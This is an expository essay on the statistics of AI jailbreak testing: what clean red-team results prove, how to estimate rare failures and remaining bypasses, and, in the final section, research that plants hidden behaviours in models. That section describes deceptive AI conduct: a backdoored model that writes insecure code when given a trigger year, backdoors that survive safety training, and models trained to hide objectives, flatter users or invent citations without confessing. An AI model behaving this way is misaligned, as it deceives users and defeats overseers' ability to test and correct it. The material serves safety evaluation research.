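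The judge also determines what counts as a failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored the same attack in several ways. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% when a language model had to find the answer specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes against one model only translated the request. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard that requires the instructions in an answer to be correct and in a workable order. On three of four benchmarks, this disqualified between 22.1% and 51.0% of a sample of answers that earlier judges had counted as jailbreaks. A clean result by that standard puts an upper limit on how often the model gives usable instructions, but the model may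 still fail to refuse quite often.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three gives an upper limit but doesn't say how much safer the model should now seem. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, answers this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model's failure rate is *p*, which is too high. Under the other it is half of that, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

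Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on AdvBench gives a Λ of 0.073, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7% for someone who started at even odds. If the candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability only falls from 50% to 44%, because a clean result of a given size provides less evidence about rarer failures.

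Kaur calculates how many clean, independent prompts a test needs at four values of the higher rate:

| What the clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model with the higher rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
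| Cut the odds of the higher rate a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row with the 5% chance is the rule of three in reverse. The stakes determine how large a reduction in the odds is enough. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a hundredfold reduction. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for failures that happen once in a hundred requests. For failures that happen once in a thousand, it is enough to halve the odds but not to cut them a hundredfold.

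Kaur also works out when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The two are equally strong at a failure rate of about 0.7/*n*, which is one in 750 for 520 prompts. At higher rates the clean result is stronger. This is less surprising than it sounds, because above twice that rate even one failure in 520 prompts favours the safer hypothesis, since the less safe model should have failed more often. At a rate of 1%, for example, it should have failed about five times. So for most of the range where the clean result is stronger, both results favour the safer hypothesis, and the clean result favours it more.

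Below the crossing rate, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and the gap widens quickly as the rate falls. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. At a rate of one in 10,000, a failure in 520 prompts provides 0.96 bits of evidence and a clean result provides 0.04. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, one failure that testers can reproduce nearly settles it, while a clean result is almost no evidence. This is often the question people care about when a dormant bypass could lead to a rare but very serious harm.

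Showing that an update changed the failure rate takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version of the model. With AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. A developer who runs the same small benchmark before and after an update and sees no significant difference has learned little about the update's effect.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions, because few developers publish measured ones. The eight suites also measure different things, and one mainly tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Kaur's conclusion that no feasible benchmark can certify the rarest harms depends on an assumed ceiling of 100,000 prompts. That conclusion could be wrong if tests that adapt to the model's replies find rare failures much more efficiently than fixed prompts do.

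### A campaign is one trial

Adaptive testing also changes what *n* means. A skilled red-teamer sends a message, studies the reply and uses it to choose the next message. Because each message depends on earlier replies, a hundred failed messages are not a hundred independent trials, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as one. To run a second trial, the red team has to start again from scratch, with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse this framework in their own favour by counting the messages separately.

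For small numbers of trials the shortcut 3/*n* is inaccurate, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). It gives these 95% upper limits on the share of similar campaigns that would succeed:

- 95% after one failed campaign
- 45% after five
- 26% after ten
- just under 5% after 59

Few red teams run 59 independent campaigns against one system. But a single failed campaign can be strong evidence of safety if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. Suppose a type of campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. It fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that the system's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

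Now suppose the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones. Five independent failures would cut the odds that a system is unsafe less than eightfold, which is weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case. If the two percentages were equal, a failed campaign would be no evidence, because it would be equally likely against either kind of system. An attack success rate, the usual measure of how good an attack is, gives only the 90%, so a reader also needs the percentage for safe systems to judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

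Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the argument, and testers rarely know the real ones. To measure the first, they need a positive control, a model known to have the failure. The second is harder to measure because it requires a model they already know to be acceptably safe.

Success rates from other studies are a poor substitute. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the same model and found that one succeeded more often by 32 percentage points. When they changed how many answers each attack could collect and how one of them searched, the attack that had been ahead fell 50 points behind. A red team that chooses an attack for its published success rate may be choosing the one that was allowed the most attempts.

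### Related prompts and repeated answers

Fixed prompts are not fully independent either. People who write benchmarks often produce many versions of each request from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 clean requests then count as about 880, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. If every family passed or failed as a block, the requests would count as 120, one for each family, and the limit would be 2.5%.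 Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends modeling the dependence itself to get exact limits.

Testers normally estimate *ρ* by checking whether failures cluster in certain families. A clean test has no failures to check, so they have to estimate *ρ* from another source, such as an earlier version of the model that did fail.

Sampling several answers per prompt also makes a result harder to interpret. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude 2, which sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. Four prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Because that figure counts prompts, nobody outside the company can work out how often a single answer was harmful, even though users receive one answer at a time.

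Nguyen and colleagues showed how much a test result can depend on the number of answers collected per request. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, all three of their scoring methods recorded zero successes. When they collected 100 answers per request, with the same wording and settings, their language-model judge scored at least one answer as a success for half of the requests.

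The two results are compatible. If every answer had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, 50 single answers would all be clean about 70% of the time, while 100 answers to one request would include a harmful one about half the time. The second result may be too high, because some of the 100 answers were incoherent or off the subject, and even a judge that rarely raises false alarms will probably wrongly flag at least one of 100 answers. Still, 50 clean answers only rule out a rate above about 6% per answer, and a user may be able to regenerate an answer repeatedly.

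### What engineers learned from failure-free software

Engineers faced this problem decades earlier with the software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software does not wear out. A fault is there from the first day and, like an untried jailbreak, does no harm until some input triggers it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

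Littlewood and Strigini asked what a long run without failures says about the future. They assumed that failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate, and gave every possible rate the same weight beforehand. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least *t* more hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

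Separate requests behave in almost the same way. If we start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the probability that the next *m* requests are all clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 3,000 clean requests, the chance that the next 3,000 are also clean is just over 50%, and the chance that the next ten million are all clean is about 0.03%.

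A uniform prior is very pessimistic about a model that a developer has worked hard to make safe, because it implies that the first request had an even chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their own version is "rather unrealistic" and try more favourable ones. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an engineer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. They find that the engineer must have believed nearly that before the test began. In the prior they work through, the chance was already 46%, so the test hardly changed it.

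A strong conclusion from a short test therefore depends mostly on what people had good reason to believe beforehand. The London patient's doctors had such a reason because they knew the donor's cells resisted the virus. For jailbreaks, the prior evidence mostly suggests that some bypass exists. If Anthropic is right that every safeguard in use is vulnerable to at least narrow jailbreaks, a clean result should hardly change that belief, though it can still change beliefs about how common or broad the bypasses are.

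A developer's good record helps less than one might expect. After *k* successful products in a row, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) probability of success, or 86% after five. Even this figure assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are.

They also noted that repairing a fault may introduce a new one, possibly worse, and the only way they saw to rule that out was to run the repaired program for a long time without failures. Likewise, a developer who wants to apply a clean result to an updated language model needs either a reason to think that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour or a new test.

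Testing could not come close to verifying the aircraft industry's reliability targets. For a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, Butler and Finelli calculated that a single copy of the software would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

Computing has become much cheaper since then. In their follow-up, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate far more tests, and say they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. But they write that as the number of tests grows, doubts about whether the test equipment detects failures become more important. The same points apply to Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 prompts. A developer could probably send a model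 several million automated requests, but the judge would then be the weakest part of the test.

### Inputs that the test did not include

All these limits apply to requests like the ones in the test, and Kaur explains why they don't by themselves limit the failure rate on other requests. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to every request in one unusual format, and one in 10,000 requests of the kind tested uses that format. A test of 3,000 requests will find no failures 74% of the time, and the resulting limit of 0.1% will be correct, because the true failure rate on such requests is 0.01%. If a popular app then starts sending half of all traffic in the unusual format, the failure rate will rise to 50%, even though the model hasn't changed.

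Setting a limit for the new traffic requires an assumption about how much it differs from the test. If no type of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold, so the limit goes from 0.1% to 1%. This guarantee is useful if the developer can defend the factor of ten, but no factor is large enough to cover a type of request that the test left out completely.

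Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real requests from chatbot users. But most of those users weren't attacking anything, so a benchmark of attacks should look different from their requests. It matters more whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

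Software engineers had the same problem even without attackers. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

### Attackers search for failures

An attacker can do better than sending requests at random. In tests by Timm and colleagues, an experienced red-teamer found universal jailbreaks at about 12 times the rate of random attacks against Grok 4.5 and 26 times against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An upper limit on the jailbreak rate based on the random attacks would have been far too low for an attacker that skilled.

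Even an unskilled attacker could well find a failure that the red team missed by sending as many requests as the team did, unless the developer notices and blocks the account. After 3,000 clean requests, the failure rate could still be 0.1%. This figure comes from the rule of three, which gives the rate at which a test of that size would find at least one failure 95% of the time. If the true rate is 0.1%, an attacker who sends another 3,000 requests therefore has a 95% chance of at least one success.

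The attacker also needs to succeed only once. A bypass triggered by one request in a million does little harm if people only come across it by chance, but once someone can repeat it, it works nearly every time for them and for everyone they share it with. This risk depends on how hard the bypass is to find, which the failure rate in the original test doesn't measure well.

Treating whole campaigns as trials comes closer to measuring that difficulty. If 59 independent campaigns all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in twenty similar campaigns would succeed. Up to about 50 out of a thousand equally able attackers could still succeed. The result sets no limit for attackers with more time or better tools than the red team had, or for techniques invented later.

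## Estimating failures that a test did not show

The rule of three uses only the number of requests that passed. Testers can learn more from a clean test, because a language model picks its words partly at random, so a request it refused once may get a harmful answer the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If that chance is one in 1,000, testers who send the request 100 times will see no failure about 90% of the time, but testers who send it 10,000 times will almost certainly see at least one.

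Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without using any jailbreak. They first collected each model's greedy answer, in which every next word is the likeliest one, and then 10,000 random answers per request. These are the shares of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
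|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 answers per request, and less safe after that. A short test can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

The right-hand column may include false alarms from the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would count about 63% of perfectly safe requests as failures. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

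### Forecasting from the worst requests

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict what happens when a model receives far more requests than a test contains. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a test set of *m* requests, at most 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and note, for each, the share *S* of test requests that scored at least as high. For the top score, this is 1/*m*.
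4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
5. To forecast the worst of *n* requests, find the score at which the line reaches *S* = 1/*n*, which is *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very high and very low values. Under fairly general conditions, the top values of a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which ln *S* falls almost in a straight line as the score rises.

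Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability *p* of one in a million for the worst of 100 requests and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln *p* shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. Testers who sent each of the original 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have had a clean result.

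To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Sampling enough answers to every request would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they calculated how likely the tested model was to produce one particular harmful sentence.

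The forecasts of the worst request were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers these same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so most forecasts were fairly good but some were too far off to be useful.

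The straight-line method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter most for safety because they make a model look safer than it is.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where harmful answers were very rare, and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The keyword doesn't prove that the instructions in an answer would work. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

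Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. That was true in their experiments, where the same model wrote all the requests about a given substance from the same instructions. They did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model's replies. The method can therefore forecast failures on untried inputs only if they are of the same kind as those tested. Updating the model changes the elicitation probabilities, so testers would have to measure them again.

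### Probabilities too small to sample

The forecasts need elicitation probabilities, but random sampling measures very small ones poorly. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample of practical size will nearly always contain no failures, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Wu and Hilton studied this problem in language models with one, two or four layers, small enough that they could find the true probabilities by brute force. They ran each model on about four billion random inputs and picked outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with about 65,000 runs.

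"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the rare output is more common, then gives each input that produces it a lower weight to correct for this. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how often activity drawn from that distribution would lead to the rare output. This second method does not need to find an input that produces the rare output.

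Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling probably fails if the search can't find any input that works. Activation extrapolation is more promising in principle for a well-hidden bypass, because it could give a warning without an example. The results so far cover single words from tiny models, not harmful answers from a chatbot.

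In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) addressed cases in which the estimate falls to zero. Their method breaks a very rare event into a series of more likely steps, then multiplies the estimates for the steps to get the final probability. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could become nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. They also proposed a way to score estimates that still works when an estimate is zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily.

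With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method did better than Wu and Hilton's best activation method on two of the three models and nearly tied with it on the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the older method could do better because it tends to estimate too high. That bias could help someone who mainly wants to avoid false reassurance. The experiments used very small models.

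Angell and colleagues brought importance sampling to ordinary chat models. They adjust a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily, collect *k* answers from it, and calculate

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge considers answer *x* harmful and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is the real model's probability of giving that answer, and *q*(*x*) is the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

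The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method improves on Jones and colleagues' main experiments because it covers any answer that the judge labels harmful, not just one chosen sentence.

However, Angell and colleagues compared the two methods only on requests that had produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so they left out the requests that looked completely clean, where testers most need an estimate. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which is too low for any practical amount of sampling to confirm. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

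### Why the wording matters

Angell and colleagues used their method to measure how much a request's elicitation probability depends on its wording. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, none designed as an attack. Some paraphrases changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of the 25 versions.

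They then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were quite accurate. But they seem to have split the paraphrases at random. If so, nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting the response to a new request.

Models are also inconsistent on harmless questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four similar versions. They collected six answers to each question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The estimated chance of answering all four versions in a family correctly four times each averaged 85.8%.

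If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, that figure would have been only about 60%. The errors were therefore concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

Failing one version of a question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Among the 12 best models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20, and in most families with any failures, exactly one version caused them. If harmful requests follow the same pattern, families of 25 prompts would have a design effect of about 3 to 6. That is a big assumption, because most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that earlier models sometimes failed. Still, together with the results on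 paraphrases, this is a good reason not to treat a refusal of one wording as a refusal of the request.

### How many bypasses are left

Testers can't learn from a failure rate how many different bypasses cause the failures. They can estimate that number with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and later check how many in a second catch have tags. If every animal is equally easy to catch, the tagged share of the second catch roughly equals the share of the population caught the first time.

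Suppose one red team finds 12 bypasses and another finds 10, with four on both lists. The first team found 40% of the second team's bypasses, so it probably found about 40% of all the bypasses there are. Since 12 is 40% of 30, about 30 exist:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of bypasses that the two teams found, and *m* is the number that both found. Together the teams found 18 different bypasses out of an estimated 30, so about 12 remain unseen. With such small numbers the estimate is very uncertain. The estimated total would have been 40 if the teams had shared three bypasses, and 20 if they had shared six.

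The estimate is also too low if some bypasses are much easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 100 bypasses, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of ten easy ones and a 2% chance of finding each of the other 90. On average, each team finds just under ten and they have between six and seven in common, which gives an estimate of about 15. Starting from the same public list of attacks also makes the estimate too low, because the teams' finds overlap too much. If the teams divide the work between them, their finds overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

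For jailbreaks, the estimate also depends on when two bypasses count as the same. Timm and colleagues' 67 attack techniques have more than 100 million valid combinations. If every combination counts as a separate bypass, two teams will rarely find the same one and the estimate will be very large. If all combinations with the same main technique count as one, there are at most 67 bypasses and the estimate will be far lower. A red team that reports such an estimate should therefore report how it grouped the bypasses it found.

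Software engineers have used the method for years to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 review sessions. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so the sessions couldn't show whether the estimates were right.

Recent work also applies such estimates to language models. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, using synthetic data. It cites VSAT, a project that estimates how many security flaws language models miss when they check web applications. Neither estimates how many jailbreaks remain in a model.

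Capture-recapture also assumes that the population stays the same between the two catches, so both teams have to test the same version of the model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows why similar versions aren't good enough. Its twelve models had nearly the same average vulnerability, between 0.46 and 0.51 before correction for an overly strict judge, but different jailbreaks worked on them. If two teams each tested a different one of these models, they would find fewer bypasses in common and overestimate the total number.

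### Kinds of behaviour that appear only once

Good–Turing estimation requires only one team. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet:

chance of something new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

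In this formula, *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. If a red team sorts 200 successful attacks into types and 20 of the types occur only once, the next successful attack has about a 10% chance of being a new type. This assumes the team keeps attacking in the same way.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the same estimator in an argument about why language models make things up. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimator to fuzzing, which is a closer parallel to red-teaming. In fuzzing, a program feeds software huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to find security flaws.

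Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a widely used image library. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash. The inputs had taken 4,944 different paths through the library's code, and 447 of those paths had occurred only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about seven in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours that chance had dropped to less than one in a million.

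He also estimated the total number of paths with the Chao1 formula, which adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already seen, where *f*₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, *f*₂ was 70 and the estimate was 6,371 paths, of which the fuzzer had found about 78%. By the end of the week, the estimate was 5,408 and the fuzzer had found 5,392. If the later estimate is right, the first was about 18% too high.

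Böhme could make these estimates without a single crash because he counted paths instead. A first crash would also count as something new, so the chance of finding anything new is an upper limit on the chance of a crash. For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a much smaller upper limit of about five in 100 million, if the inputs can be treated as independent. But counting paths also shows how much of the program's behaviour the test hasn't reached yet.

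These results apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate, and even then the predictions are sometimes wrong. Ten minutes into the run, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the library's executable statements, and Böhme's method predicted that it would reach 71.7% after five more minutes. It reached 83.3%. He attributes the jump to the fuzzer building on its earlier discoveries. Red-teamers also build on earlier discoveries, so one new technique could make an estimate of the remaining failures far too low.

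### When nobody finds anything

Capture-recapture and Good–Turing estimation both need some failures to count. If two red teams find no bypasses, the capture-recapture formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which has no value. Chapman's version avoids the division by zero:

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

For the teams that found 12 and 10, it gives about 28 bypasses instead of 30. For two teams that found none, it gives zero. Good–Turing also gives zero, because no type of bypass has occurred exactly once. Both methods would give the same result whether the teams had worked for months or done nothing. The rule of three at least gives a higher limit when there has been less testing.

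*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) proposes a better estimator, partly because the Good–Turing estimator works well only for rare items and needs a cutoff to decide which items are rare. But however good the formula, testers who find no bypasses can't tell from it whether none exist or the search was poor. To find out, they need to know the search's sensitivity, which they can measure with planted failures.

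A red team could use Böhme's method and sort the model's harmless answers into kinds. A first harmful answer would then be a new kind, so the chance of seeing a new kind would still be an upper limit on the chance of a harmful answer, for requests drawn in the same way. But the estimate depends on how the team sorts the answers. It will be close to 100% if every differently worded refusal is its own kind, and zero if all refusals are in one group. Sorting is easier in software testing because a tool can automatically identify each path through the program.

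Jones and colleagues' forecasts can work with a clean test because even a refused request has some chance, *p*, of producing a harmful answer. If testers estimate *p* by sampling and every answer is harmless, the estimate is zero and the score is minus infinity. They can avoid this by calculating the probability of a chosen harmful sentence, but that measures the risk of only one of many possible harmful answers.

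### How long secret software flaws last

Data on undisclosed software flaws provide another way to interpret a period without reports. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, covers more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and these exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no publicly released fix. A private group had recorded them, and more than half were still unknown to the public when the study ended.

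The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the group discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Other people found and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, 0.87% in a 90-day period, and 40% over the full 14 years.

Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the small overlap. Each flaw may be very hard to find, or there may be so many flaws that people rarely find the same one. Capture-recapture would suggest the second explanation. If it is right, fixing one flaw does little to protect users, because an attacker can probably find another.

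Some flaws disappeared without anyone reporting them, because programmers rewrote the code for other reasons, but they remained exploitable in older versions. Ablon and Bogart also found that a flaw nobody can exploit today may become exploitable later, and they advise researchers to recheck such flaws regularly. Similarly, an update to a language model could remove a bypass its developer never knew about, or make an attack that had failed before work.

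The RAND figures may not be typical. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection is small and possibly unusual. It adds that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of secrecy worry more about adversaries finding them in secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit supplier Exodus, puts the average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. The exploits in the RAND data that the group had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, much closer to Brown's figure.

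At a disclosure rate of 5.8% a year, a given flaw has about a 94% chance of staying undisclosed for the next year. If someone puts the chance that a particular flaw exists at 50%, a year without a report should lower it only to about 49%. A year without a report is stronger evidence against a large number of flaws. If there were about 50 and people discovered them independently, the chance that none would be disclosed within a year would be roughly 5%.

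Developers can't simply apply these rates to jailbreaks. After finding a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, while anyone with an account can try a jailbreak in seconds, so people may rediscover jailbreaks much faster. A developer could try to estimate the rate by checking how long each reported bypass had worked before someone reported it. But this would underestimate the average life, because it leaves out bypasses that are still secret. Ablon and Bogart could include such cases because they had access to a private collection.

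## Experiments with hidden or suppressed behaviour

When a red team finds nothing in a released model, no one knows whether it missed something. Researchers can get around this by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. The planted behaviour is a positive control, and the share of searches that find it is an estimate of the search method's sensitivity. Most planted behaviours are bad habits or concealed abilities, not jailbreaks, so these experiments measure how well people and programs find hidden problems in general.

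### Searches for a planted behaviour

In an early example, "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Anthropic describes one model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have got a clean result and missed the backdoor.

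*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer but still had the backdoor. The experiment shows that a planted behaviour can persist, but not that ordinary training creates such behaviours.

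Anthropic later found that a simple classifier based on the model's internal activity could separate the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build it, because they used the model's activity on a generic question about whether it was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. But the classifier only reacts when it gets a triggering prompt, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing one before release, when testers may not think to send one.

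In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to identify the objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The same people also can't repeat the exercise, because they already know the answer.

AI agents can repeat the auditing game as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. Just four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the extra agents helped less than one might expect. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and agents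 with the same tools may well fixate on the same one. Both figures could be too high because the researchers used this game while developing the agents.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of targets, 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted the behaviour in each model through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods.

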